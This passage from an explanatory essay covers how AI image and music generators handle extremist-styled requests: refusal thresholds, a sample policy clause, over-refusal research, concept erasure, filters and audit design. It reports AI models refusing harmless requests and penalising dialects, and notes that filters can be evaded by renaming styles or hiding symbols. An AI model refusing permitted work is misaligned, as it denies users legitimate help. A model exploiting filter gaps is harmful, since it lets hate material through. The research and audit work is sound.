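The generator can also add the second cue itself. If it adds an eagle to the poster picnic, an output classifier may detect Nazi imagery, but the eagle is no further evidence about a user who never mentioned one. A company that counts cues should count only those the user supplied.

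Publishing the rules also makes cues less reliable. Once propagandists learn that a slogan triggers a refusal, they can leave it out of the prompt and add it afterwards in other software. Satirists and historians will then make up a larger share of the people who still type it into the prompt.

Occasionally, cues are stronger evidence together than they would be if they were independent, as when the slogan "Healthy soil, healthy children" appears on a Third Reich poster. So a company can't correct for dependence by discounting every second cue. It has to ask whether the harmless purpose that explains the first cue also explains the second. For example, the film set explains the eagle but not a footer with the telephone number of a real far-right party's local branch.

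### Putting a price on each outcome

The same invented figures show what weighing harm against value would involve. Let p be the probability that a request is ill-meant, h the harm that the work would do if it is, and v the value of the work to a harmless user. If refusing counts as zero, producing the work is worth

$$(1-p)v - ph$$

on average, and the company should refuse outright rather than produce the whole work when p/(1 − p) is greater than v/h. If the harm is 20 times the value, the two are equal when p is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. One flag, which is right 3.5 percent of the time, would not justify refusing. If the harm is 100 times the value, as it might be for a clone of Hitler's voice, the threshold falls to 1 percent and the same flag would be enough.

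In this calculation, partial compliance produces a work with less value and less harm. Suppose the full picture has a value of 1 and a harm of 20, and removing one element lowers these to 0.9 and 2. The best choice in each row has the highest number.

| Evidence | Probability of ill intent | Produce | Partly | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises no flag | 0.02% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| One flag | 3.5% | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0 |
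| Flag plus an independent second cue | 42% | −7.8 | −0.3 | 0 |

With these numbers, partial compliance is best when there is some suspicion but not much. It works because the model can remove the source of most of the harm. That may be true of the emblem in the neon landscape, but it is doubtful for the wordless march. If the band's name were replaced with a description of distorted guitars, the music could serve a rally just as well, so h would hardly fall. The reason to make the march is that it was unlikely to cause much harm in the first place.

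Nobody can measure h or v this precisely. The table also leaves out the harm done by a refusal, although a Hindu family told that their greeting card is hateful is harmed by more than the lack of a card. The calculation is more useful to policy writers than to a model deciding on a single request, because the writers can debate their estimates beforehand and publish the conclusions.

### A sample clause

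A published clause needs some parts that nobody can override and others that can give way. OpenAI calls these hard rules and defaults. It adds short examples, often of difficult requests near an important boundary, and likens the need for them to the way a written constitution needs rulings on particular cases. A clause on style could follow the same pattern:

A model should not refuse a request only because of its genre, its visual or musical style, or the artist it names. It should refuse if the finished work would promote a violent extremist cause or demean people because of a protected trait, and it should judge this by considering the style together with the words, the title and any stated use. It should leave out the emblems of extremist groups unless the request indicates a critical, historical, religious or fictional use. If it leaves anything out, it should tell the user what it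 was.

The third sentence would be a default, so that a museum or a games studio could change it for its own product. The others would be hard rules. These examples come in pairs, with a small change in the request and a different response:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| A family picnic as a Third Reich poster | Draw it, with ordinary faces and figures |
| The same poster, with a line about pure blood and a real party's telephone number | Refuse the whole poster |
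| A synthwave landscape with a black sun | Draw an eclipse |
| A synthwave game level where the twelve-rayed wheel hangs in the villain's fortress | Draw the wheel |
| A march like those of a neo-Nazi band | Compose it from a description of the sound |
| The same march, to open the band's next rally | Refuse |

The model refuses the entire second poster because the user has revealed its purpose, as in OpenAI's bomb example. For the Alpine watercolour, it only needs to decline the flattering caption.

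### Testing the clause for vagueness

One way to find vague wording in a rule is to imagine a strict and a lenient reviewer both applying it honestly, and look for requests on which they would disagree. They would agree about the drill verse and the Alpine watercolour, because the rule's first sentence forbids refusing a request over its genre or named artist, and neither user asks for anything more.

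Reviewers could disagree about the cheerful song, even though it is the easiest of the seven. Its lyrics might call for the minority to leave while complimenting their cooking, and a lenient reviewer could say that this does not demean anyone. OpenAI also refers to demeaning language in its rule on hatred, but clarifies its meaning with an example in which the model refuses to list reasons for putting Christians into camps. The sample clause should cover such demands directly, with "or call for violence against them or their expulsion" added after "demean people".

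The clause should also specify which people it protects. Anthropic names ethnicity, national origin and caste among its protected attributes. OpenAI's shorter list mentions race and religion and ends with "etc.", so a reviewer has to guess the rest. A company should publish the full list. It should also state whether the clause covers songs like the Dutch one against a centre for asylum seekers, which opposed a government decision but may have appealed to listeners who wanted the asylum seekers gone. The amended wording would allow a song against opening the centre but not one in favour of expelling Syrians.

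"Promote" is harder to fix. The strict reviewer might say that any heroic painting of a blond family promotes a racial ideal through the bodies it shows, which are content, so the first sentence doesn't protect the picnic. One remedy is to add: "Treat a work as promotion only if no reasonable harmless purpose explains the request." The lenient reviewer must then name a purpose, and the strict one can check it against each detail. Parody would explain the heroic family and the line about pure blood, but it would be harder to explain a real party's telephone number that way. "Reasonable" is still vague, but the reviewers can now argue about whether a specific purpose fits the details.

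They disagree about whether "emblems" covers symbols that also have innocent uses, such as the Odal rune, and no general definition will settle that. The company needs a dated list that gives a default for each symbol, as Meta's groups do, and someone has to keep it current. The list should be an appendix to a better rule, because a list of banned symbols is a bad rule by itself.

The two reviewers might also disagree about how much evidence "indicates" a religious use. For the Diwali card, the festival's name should be enough. Adding an example to the published table would settle this more easily than adding another sentence to the clause.

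With these changes, the second and third sentences would read:

> 2. Refuse if the finished work would promote a violent extremist cause, or if it would demean people, or call for their expulsion or for violence against them, because of a protected trait listed below. Consider the style together with the words, the title and any stated use. Treat a work as promotion only if no reasonable harmless purpose explains the request.
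> 3. Leave out the emblems marked "omit by default" in the dated list below, unless the request indicates a critical, historical, religious or fictional use.

A neo-Nazi who reads the examples will learn to ask for the march without mentioning the rally, and the model will compose it. Keeping the clause secret would prevent some of this, but then the film composer could not tell whether a refusal was a mistake or company policy.

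## Training models and filters to apply a rule

To make a model follow a published clause, a company can train the model on examples of what to refuse and what to produce, remove a style from the model, or add a filter that checks requests and results. The sample clause is awkward to implement with any of these methods because it requires the model to consider style but never to refuse for style alone.

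### How a model learns to refuse the wrong things

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a language model on harmful requests paired with refusals. They usually mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't end up refusing everything. The training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first error is large when the model fails to refuse a harmful request, and the second is large when it fails to answer a harmless one. The developers balance the two errors by choosing α, a number between 0 and 1.

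Either error can occur whatever makes a request harmful. Suppose every training example that mentions a Third Reich poster also has a racist slogan and ends in a refusal. The model can get all of these examples right by refusing in response to the slogan, the mention of the poster, or both. If the harmless examples are all about recipes and homework, training won't correct a model that refuses because a poster is mentioned.

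Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless but suspect-looking cues "refusal triggers". In one example, a user asks for help creating a testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also links refusal to "Can you help me" and "create a video".

To measure the effect, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request without its harmful part. Instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became instructions for opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They made three more versions of each rewritten request, each less like the original. They tested all of these requests on a version of Meta's Llama 3 that seldom refused anything before the training. The table gives the share of these harmless requests that the model refused.

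| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only (α = 1) | Harmless examples included (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same details | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Rewording made almost no difference, so the model had learned more than a list of phrases. By the same logic, a model that wrongly refuses "Third Reich poster" would probably also refuse "German propaganda art of the 1930s."

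To remedy this, Xue and colleagues used the rewritten requests as the harmless examples in the training set, each with a helpful answer. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. After training with the ordinary examples, the model refused 57 percent of a set of everyday requests and 96 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems. With the 248 rewritten examples, it refused 21 percent of the everyday requests and 1 percent of the arithmetic problems. But it failed to refuse 8 percent of the harmful requests in one test, up from 1.4 percent, and it still refused more everyday requests than the 5 percent it had refused before any safety training.

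### Teaching a model to tell lookalikes apart

"How to kill a Python process" is a question about stopping a computer program, but it looks like a question about killing. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked such lookalikes during ordinary safety training and found that refusals of harmful requests and of harmless lookalikes rose together. Their explanation is that each training example changes the model's weights, and the change spreads to other requests in proportion to how similarly the model treats them:

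$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here x is a harmful request in the training set, x′ is some other request, and K measures how much adjusting the model's output for one changes its output for the other. K was high between harmful requests and requests that resembled them, and stayed high throughout training. Teaching the model to refuse the harmful requests therefore also taught it to refuse the similar ones.

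Lu and colleagues added a stage they call contrastive refinement before ordinary safety training. Using 250 lookalikes and 500 harmful requests, they adjusted the model's earlier layers so that its internal representations of the two groups moved apart. The table shows the share of lookalikes that each model answered on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusal. The safety column shows the share of responses to harmful requests that a separate model judged safe.

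| Model | Ordinary safety training | Lookalikes added to that training | Contrastive stage first | Safety, ordinary and contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72%, 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95%, 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93%, 91% |

The models lost a little general ability. Llama's score on one set of science questions, for example, fell from 45 to 39 percent. The ordinary training here used 20,000 Alpaca examples, about as many as Xue and colleagues used, and the models still answered most lookalikes in most tests. The model in Xue and colleagues' study therefore probably refused nearly all arithmetic partly because of its training settings, and a company shouldn't expect such a large improvement from 248 examples.

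Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why models go on refusing lookalikes even when the training set includes them with the right answers. Refusals are repetitive, so the changes they make to the weights point in nearly the same direction and add up. Helpful answers differ from one another, and their changes are more scattered. Even the change from a correctly answered lookalike can point partly in the direction of refusal. Chen and colleagues subtract that part before applying it:

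$$\tilde{g} = g - Pg$$

In the formula g − Pg, g is the change that a lookalike would cause, and Pg is the part of that change along the main directions of the harmful examples. If g were (3, 4) and the harmful examples' only main direction were the first axis, Pg would be (3, 0) and the model would receive only (0, 4). The paper combines this with its own contrastive step.

Llama-2-13B answered 20 percent of the hardest lookalikes before any of this training and 59 percent after plain training on a set that included 100 lookalikes. Adding the contrastive step raised this to 66 percent, adding the subtraction instead raised it to 70, and adding both raised it to 73. For this model, most of the gain came from including lookalikes in the training set. But plain training lowered the share that Google's Gemma answered on the same test from 62 to 58 percent. Adding either step alone raised it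 to slightly above 62, and adding both raised it to 70.

Contrastive refinement did worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in Lu and colleagues' own, and on some benchmarks it did worse than plain training with lookalikes. Chen and colleagues had retrained it on their own data, which may have lowered its scores.

### A training set for the poster picnic

None of these experiments concerned artistic style, but the same approach should work for it. The developer writes harmless requests that share the suspect style with the harmful ones, and harmful requests that don't have it:

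| Request | Style | Response to teach |
|---|---|---|
| A family picnic | Third Reich poster | Draw it, with ordinary faces and figures |
| The same picnic, with a line about pure blood and a real party's telephone number | Third Reich poster | Refuse |
| A family picnic | Children's-book watercolour | Draw it |
| The same picnic, with the same line and number | Children's-book watercolour | Refuse |
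| A recruitment poster for a real youth group, with the slogan "Healthy soil, healthy children" | Cartoon | Draw it |
| The same recruitment poster and slogan | Third Reich poster | Refuse |

In the first four rows, each style appears once with the racist line and once without it, so a model that reacted to the style would get half of them wrong. But a model trained only on these rows could learn to ignore style, which would go further than the clause does. The last two rows prevent this because they differ only in style and have different answers. A Nazi-looking poster with that slogan might be a film prop, but that explanation doesn't apply to a real youth group recruiting members.

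The developer would need many sets like this, with other subjects, slogans and styles, or the model might learn only that telephone numbers are dangerous. Some sets should involve music, with a march for a film, the same march for a neo-Nazi rally, and a gentle folk tune for the same rally.

### Whether the training itself penalises a dialect

Many developers also use a **reward model**, a separate model that scores possible answers in place of human judges. The main model learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model is biased by how a text sounds, the main model can learn that bias without being trained on any examples of refusals.

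Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The African American Language texts were a mix of machine translations and human writing. The models matched human preferences 4 percent less accurately on average for the African American Language texts, and they often preferred the mainstream version.

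A model asked for a Chicago drill verse might write it in stiff standard English because the reward model scores that higher, and nobody would count the result as a refusal. Mire and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and their study doesn't cover London drill, which uses a different dialect. Before training with its own reward model, a developer could test it with fairly little effort by having it score the same verse in drill's dialect and in standard English.

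### Removing a style from an image model

Concept erasure stops an image generator from responding to a concept in a prompt, such as an artist's style, rather than teaching it to refuse the request. The generator converts a prompt's words into numbers that guide it as it turns random noise into a picture. Erasure changes the model's weights, or intervenes during generation, so that "Van Gogh" no longer guides the picture towards thick, swirling paint. A user who asks for a harbour or a vase of flowers in his style still gets that subject, but in a more neutral style.

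It is difficult to erase one artist's style without changing anything else. To measure the side effects, researchers generate pictures in other artists' styles before and after the erasure and calculate the FID, a distance between the two sets of images, where 0 means no measured difference. When *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) removed Van Gogh's style, the distances were 2.44 for Monet, 4.80 for Caravaggio, 5.86 for Picasso and 8.59 for Andy Warhol. AdaVD, an older method, did slightly better on Warhol and worse on the other three. Negative prompting, a cruder technique that tells the generator what to avoid, produced several distances above 90 when used to remove Picasso's style.

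Warhol changed most, which is odd because his flat screen prints look nothing like Van Gogh's work. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) offers a possible reason. An artist's style depends on more of the model's components than an object does, and removing a style causes damage that is less concentrated among similar concepts. A developer who removed a poster style and checked only other posters could therefore miss damage elsewhere.

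*GrOCE* (2025) reports a better result. Its method, which looks for clusters of related words and visual features instead of a single name, removed Van Gogh's style with a distance of exactly 0 for Picasso, Monet and Caravaggio. This suggests that it left prompts for those three artists untouched, but it doesn't show what happens when a user asks for a starry night in thick paint without naming an artist.

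Even measuring whether a style has been removed is difficult. A common score measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and a low score is taken to mean that removal succeeded. As *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) points out, a picture that shows the right scene without the style can score higher than one that gets the scene wrong and keeps some of the style, which would rank the better removal as worse. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead uses GPT-5 to identify the style, and also measures how much the pictures differ from the artist's real work. Its ten test cases include Rembrandt, the illustrator Kelly McKernan and a manga series.

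A political style would probably be harder to remove cleanly than Van Gogh's. Hohlwein's advertisements and his Nazi posters share a style, so removing the style of Third Reich posters from a model could also remove much of early German advertising.

The more basic objection is that erasure can't depend on context. Once the developer has altered the weights, the historian, the film designer and the neo-Nazi all get the same weakened picture. If the developer erased the swastika, the Hindu family couldn't have it on their Diwali card. With a method that intervenes while the model runs, the company could in principle switch erasure on for some requests and off for others, but it would still need a way to decide which.

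### One concept under two names

Both refusal training and erasure usually start from a concept's name, but other words may lead the model to produce the same thing. *A Concept is More Than a Word* found that erasing the video game character Mario worked noticeably less well when prompts described him without naming him, even with a method designed to cover more than the name.

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, found a similar gap in refusal training. They used Janus-Pro, a text-and-image model, and chose pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden material. They first taught the model a rare expression for feet, then trained it in text to refuse requests that used the usual words. It refused 89 percent of requests with the usual words but only 24 percent with the rare expression. The training hadn't reduced its ability to draw feet.

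The results varied a lot between training runs. Because the researchers planted the expression themselves, the 24 percent figure is weak evidence of how often such gaps occur in commercial systems. But extremists invent names for styles, and "fashwave" would have meant nothing to most developers when it first appeared. Training on "Third Reich poster" might likewise have no effect on "traditional German poster", even if the model draws nearly the same picture for both.

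Aerni and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings got about 6 percent of the checked details wrong, and the descriptions got 45 percent wrong. This is a problem for any system in which a chat model decides in words whether a picture will be acceptable. The model might approve the poster picnic without predicting that the generator will put an eagle on the basket, so a person or another program has to check the finished picture.

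### Filters that look at the picture

The simplest output classifiers sort images into fixed categories such as violence or sexual content. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested three moderation tools on images from five generators, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores varied widely by category. OpenAI's tool scored 0.94 for violence, but all three tools scored between 0.46 and 0.49 for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI's tool caught 4.3 percent of the images that people had judged to be hate speech, and Amazon's caught 6.8 percent. Google's ShieldGemma caught 56 percent, but only 22 percent of the images it flagged for hate were hateful.

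OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no specific category for hate speech or stereotypes, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted a flag in any category as a detection. Testing the tools on content they have no specific category for is a little harsh, but a company that relied on them would have the same gap in its defences.

People found these images harder to judge too. The eight annotators agreed much less about hate speech (0.61) than about violence (0.85), on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. An image of a rally with British flags divided them, even though they all came from the same country's culture. A classifier can't learn the right answer for such an image if the people who label its training data don't agree on one.

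*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a more extreme case, in which the large shapes in a picture of an ordinary scene form a slur or a hate symbol. The researchers collected 1,571 such images, and human annotators saw the message immediately in 1,031 of them. The table shows the share of the images that the best system of each type flagged.

| Type of system | Number tested | Best result, hidden slurs | Best result, hidden symbols |
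|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifiers | 6 | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Vision-language models | 9 | 10.2% | 9.0% |

A **vision-language model** takes pictures and text together and can answer questions about the pictures. The models had more trouble seeing hidden hateful content than recognising it as hateful. GPT-4o recognised all the slurs and symbols when they appeared openly, but flagged only 2 to 3 percent of the pictures that hid them. The models could hardly find hidden digits either. Qu and colleagues traced the failure to the component that converts images into numbers, which grouped the pictures by scene and largely ignored the overall pattern.

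Blurring each picture and adjusting its contrast before the check raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3 to 70 percent. This part of the study measured only how many hateful pictures the systems caught, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones they would flag after the same changes. The researchers also trained a classifier and tested it on both hateful and harmless illusions. It was right 93.8 percent of the time on pictures made in the same way as its training data.

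The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may detect such patterns better. The result still suggests a weakness that matters for style, because the low viewpoint and the grouping of figures in a Third Reich poster are also features of the whole picture. A filter that relies on details could detect the sandwiches and miss the arrangement. This is only a guess, since Qu and colleagues tested hidden messages, not ordinary composition.

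### Filters that read a written policy

A company can also give a vision-language model its rule in plain words and ask whether a picture breaks it. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) does this with a paragraph defining hate speech and a few criteria for applying it. One criterion covers memes whose picture and caption are each harmless but convey a hateful message together. The sample clause similarly requires a model to consider style together with the words.

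With these instructions and no special training, GPT-4o classified 76.9 percent of 2,000 memes correctly. The best of five prize-winning systems built for this set of memes got 76.5 percent, although several of the five were better than GPT-4o at ranking memes from least to most hateful. The comparison doesn't show how much the written definition helped, because the models Van and Wu list with simpler instructions were older and weaker. GPT-4o also missed some wordplay, which is a drawback for a filter that has to recognise dog whistles.

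Van and Wu then had GPT-4o repair 490 hateful memes. The model first decided whether the hate came from the picture, the words or the combination, then replaced only the offending part. Human judges found 88 percent of the results free of hate, compared with 60 percent when the system replaced the picture or the words at random. Repairs worked less well when the hate came from the combination (82 percent) than when it came from the words alone (94 percent). Partial compliance should have the same weakness. A model can easily remove a black sun from a landscape, but it is harder to know what to change when a slogan and a style are objectionable only in combination.

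Pictures without words are harder still, and most of the seven requests would produce one. *MemeSense* (Adak, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies the social norm a meme might violate, compares the meme with similar examples and explains why it is unsuitable. On memes without text, its explanations scored 0.71 for similarity to reference explanations, against 0.51 for the best rival. The system wrongly passed 6 of 51 such memes as safe, usually because its first step had identified the wrong norm.

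All the memes in Adak and colleagues' collection were harmful, so a system that flagged everything as harmful would have caught them all. Far more of the memes were vulgar or sexual than hateful, and the study offers little evidence about political symbols. Adak and colleagues warn that their system could suppress satire it misclassifies, and recommend using it only to support other judgements.

### Matching the method to the rule

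Each method suits a different kind of rule:

| Method | Rule it can carry out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training with matched examples | A lasting rule that depends on what the user asks for | Compose a march, but not for a neo-Nazi rally |
| Concept erasure | A ban with no exceptions | Never imitate a particular living artist |
| Classifier with fixed categories | A ban on something plainly visible, whatever its purpose | No gore in an app for children |
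| Model that reads a written policy | A rule with exceptions, or with a list that changes | Allow a swastika on a Diwali card but not on a party banner |

Most of the sample clause calls for the first and last of these. Matched examples can teach the model not to refuse because of style alone and to tell users what it has left out. The dated list of symbols belongs in a written policy, because someone can add the red triangle to a document in a minute, while retraining takes much longer and may disrupt other behaviour. Erasure is unsuitable because even the clause's default against extremist emblems allows for history, criticism and fiction.

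The policy-reading model should receive the user's request along with the finished picture. Otherwise it could block a swastika that the first model had correctly drawn for Diwali. For the wordless march, the model may have only the request to read. The filters tested here judge images, so a company that wants to keep the march from being used at a rally has to rely on what the user says about it.

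## Auditing for both kinds of error

After training a model on matched examples and giving a filter a written policy, a company still doesn't know whether the whole system follows the clause. The system may refuse to make innocent posters, produce hateful ones, or both. Anyone with an account and a modest budget can learn a lot about these errors by sending requests that differ in only one respect and comparing how often the system refuses.

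The audit has to measure both errors because the rate of one may not predict the rate of the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. In one of their tests, the Indian model Airavata refused 41 percent of the harmless prompts and still complied with 12 percent of the harmful ones, while a small Qwen model made each mistake less than 1 percent of the time. However, Cheng and colleagues found a strong link between caution and safety in the image generators they tested, so an auditor can't assume either pattern.

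### Crossing content with style

In the simplest design, the tester requests four versions of one scene, such as the family picnic. The tester asks for it as a children's-book watercolour and as a Third Reich poster, then repeats both requests with a line about pure blood added. The rap-label experiments similarly kept the lyrics constant and changed only the name of the genre.

The design also needs requests that are harmful only in combination, such as the youth group's recruitment poster with the slogan "Healthy soil, healthy children", which is harmless as a cartoon but not as a Third Reich poster. Here are some invented refusal rates for a full audit with many scenes:

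| Content | Neutral style | Suspect style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10% | 15% |
| Hateful | 80% | 88% |
| Harmful only with the suspect style | 12% | 30% |

If R is the refusal rate in a cell, the **style penalty** is the rise in refusals that the style causes on harmless content:

$$R(\text{harmless, suspect}) - R(\text{harmless, neutral}) = 15 - 10 = 5 \text{ points}$$

The **leak rate** is the share of harmful requests for which the system delivers the harmful work. If every request that the system didn't refuse produced what the user wanted, the leak rate is 20 percent for hateful content in a neutral style, 12 percent for hateful content in a suspect style and 70 percent for the harmful combinations. The tester should report these rates separately because an average would hide the 70 percent. The cheerful song belongs with hateful content in a neutral style.

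The bottom row also shows whether the system responds to the combination of slogan and style or only to the style. Refusals rise by 18 points there, from 12 to 30 percent. If the system reacted only to the style, the rise would probably be about 5 points, as it was for harmless content. The other 13 points suggest that the system sometimes connects the slogan with the style, though not often enough.

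The closest published design is for picture editing. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with nine instructions, some neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), some meant to reduce harm (such as blurring sensitive details) and some meant to increase it. They sent all 5,940 combinations to four systems. Google's system blocked 87 percent of the harmful instructions, but only 24 percent of the neutral instructions when the picture itself was unsafe. OpenAI's figures were 82 and 22 percent. Both systems' decisions evidently depended more on the words than on the picture.

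Yang and colleagues also found that harmless pictures can raise suspicion because of their subject, as when a safe picture comes from the violence category. Their published allow rates imply that Google's system blocked about 11 percent of harmless edits to such pictures, compared with 3.6 percent for everyday photographs. (The paper gives 14 percent instead of 11, but that figure seems to include edits to unsafe pictures.) A penalty for style would look much the same, but the study varied the pictures' subjects, not their style.

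### Keeping everything else the same

A matched pair is useful only if its two versions differ in style alone, but models can react to features that nobody would think to control. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models the same written requests with and without a blank white picture attached. The picture file was identical for every request in a condition. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model refused, out of 100 in each group.

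| Model | Neutral requests, without and with the blank picture | Borderline requests, without and with the blank picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2%, 2% | 12%, 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2%, 2% | 12%, 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1%, 14% | 11%, 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0%, 2% | 16%, 13% |

The borderline requests were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. On three of the four models, the blank picture raised refusals of these requests by 23 to 51 points. On the same three models, it reduced harmful answers to a matched set of harmful requests by only 5 to 18 points.

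Suppose a tester describes the watercolour in words but uploads an old poster as a reference for the Third Reich style. The attachment could cause any extra refusals. Adding a blank picture to the watercolour request might not solve the problem, because Zhang and colleagues found that colour, size and drawn content also affected some models. Flash-Lite refused 22 more requests out of 100 with a black canvas than with a white one. The tester should either use no attachments or give each request a reference poster, with both posters the same size and similarly dark.

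The tester should also word each style in several ways, because wording can affect whether a system refuses. OpenAI's editing system refused every request that used one of Yang and colleagues' harmful instructions but allowed a third of those that used another, although a moderation tool had scored the two instructions as equally risky. One style, for example, could be requested as "Third Reich poster", as "German propaganda art of the 1930s" and through a plain description of low viewpoints and heavy lettering. If the system refuses only the versions that contain "Reich", it is reacting to the word rather than the style.

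The neutral style should also be as specific as the suspect one. "A picnic as a 1930s Swiss railway poster" is a better match for "a picnic as a Third Reich poster" than "a picnic" alone, because it also names a country, a period and a kind of poster. Adding a prompt for a Soviet poster would help show whether the system treats all political styles alike.

Even a respectable context can make a model refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports an experiment that placed text about a supreme court before harmless prompts. With French prompts about violence, a small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 15 to 40 percent. A company that expects "for a museum exhibition" to reduce refusals should test that phrase separately, with and without the suspect style.

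Testers should send each request in a new conversation. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes tests of paired texts in African American and standard English. When the prompt contrasted the two dialects, one model refused 11 percent of the time for both. If testers put both versions of a request in one prompt, they can't attribute a refusal to either version. They should also send the two versions at about the same time, because commercial models can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions and companies update their filters without notice.

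### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Testers often detect a chat model's refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", but this method tends to overcount them. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) warns that a widely used phrase list also contains "self-care" and "harm reduction", so it counts some helpful answers as refusals. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses a better method, in which the phrase list classifies the obvious cases and a language model classifies the mixed ones. This method correctly classified a long reply that declined to write an insulting tweet and then offered to write a kind one.

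Image generators can fail without explanation. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates refusals where the system blocks the request and returns an error from refusals where the model writes that it won't help. Testers should record which kind occurred when they can tell, because a company would fix a blocked prompt and an overcautious model differently. They should retry requests that fail because of timeouts or server faults, since those failures aren't evidence about the policy.

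Partial compliance needs its own category. In a count of refusals, a Diwali card without its swastika and a Third Reich picnic with ordinary faces would both pass as successes, although only the picnic follows the sample clause. So the tester has to look at the pictures and record what the system left out and whether it told the user. A style penalty based on refusals alone will be too low if the system quietly turns suspect styles into neutral ones.

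### Who should label the requests

The tester can label the harmless and hateful cells while writing them, since they were designed to be clear. People should label the combination cells, because it is harder to judge whether a slogan and a style together promote Nazism. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to judge whether generated videos with sound were harmful. All three models agreed on only 62 percent of the videos, while three trained experts agreed on 96 percent. The models sometimes missed harm that arose from the sound and picture together, which is the kind of harm the combination cells contain. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise found that automated judges agreed much better about refusals than about harm, so it is reasonable to let software count refusals.

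The labellers should know the genre or symbol well. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) makes this point about reggaeton and trap, whose slang has connotations that a fluent Spanish speaker can miss. For a drill verse, the labellers should include people who listen to drill. For the swastika, they should include Hindus and Jews, because each group may notice something the other doesn't.

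General knowledge of other cultures is a poor substitute for knowledge of the relevant one. Jang and colleagues gave a language model background knowledge about East Asia and asked it to rate the harm in scenes with a hidden meaning that is hostile there. Its average score was 7.67 out of 10, compared with 7.45 when it was given no regional knowledge and 7.16 when it was given knowledge about Europe. The study tested a model rather than human labellers, but it suggests that a panel of European historians would be a poor choice to judge a symbol from Korea.

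Labellers also have to answer two questions separately. The first is what the work conveys and to whom, which takes cultural knowledge. The second is whether the company's rule forbids it, which takes a close reading of the rule. A Jewish labeller might find a Hindu swastika upsetting and still agree that the rule allows it. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) offers a practical format for the second question by giving every prompt its own written criteria and exemptions. One prompt requests abusive song lyrics, and its criteria exempt dialogue for a fictional villain and published lyrics quoted for analysis.

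The tester should keep a record of disagreement among labellers. Suppose ten German and ten Indian viewers look at the youth group's poster, and nine of the Germans but only three of the Indians think it promotes Nazism. A majority vote of all 20 would label the poster "harmful", by 12 to 8, and the label wouldn't show that seven of the ten Indian viewers disagreed. The tester should instead store every answer with the labeller's background and calculate the leak rate separately with each group's labels. If the rate is 70 percent by the German labels and 40 percent by the Indian ones, the company should publish both figures.

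Jang and colleagues included a hostile symbol or gesture in their collection only if two researchers accepted it, at least one of them a native speaker from the region. They removed items whose meaning was disputed, which suits a test that needs clear answers. An audit of style should keep disputed items, because many real requests will resemble them, but report them separately.

Some requests have no single correct answer even when everyone agrees on what the picture means. For example, Yang and colleagues describe a user who wants to brighten a violent photograph. The edit adds no harm itself, but it could make the photograph more effective if shared. They counted refusals as a success in such cases but acknowledged that this was debatable. A fairer method is to judge each company by its own published rule and, where the rule doesn't cover the request, to report what the system did without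 calling it an error.

### How many requests are enough

Small audits often can't detect a bias of realistic size. Suppose a system really refuses 10 percent of harmless requests in a neutral style and 15 percent in a suspect one. The tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. With unrelated requests in the two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

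$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85\,]}{(0.15 - 0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

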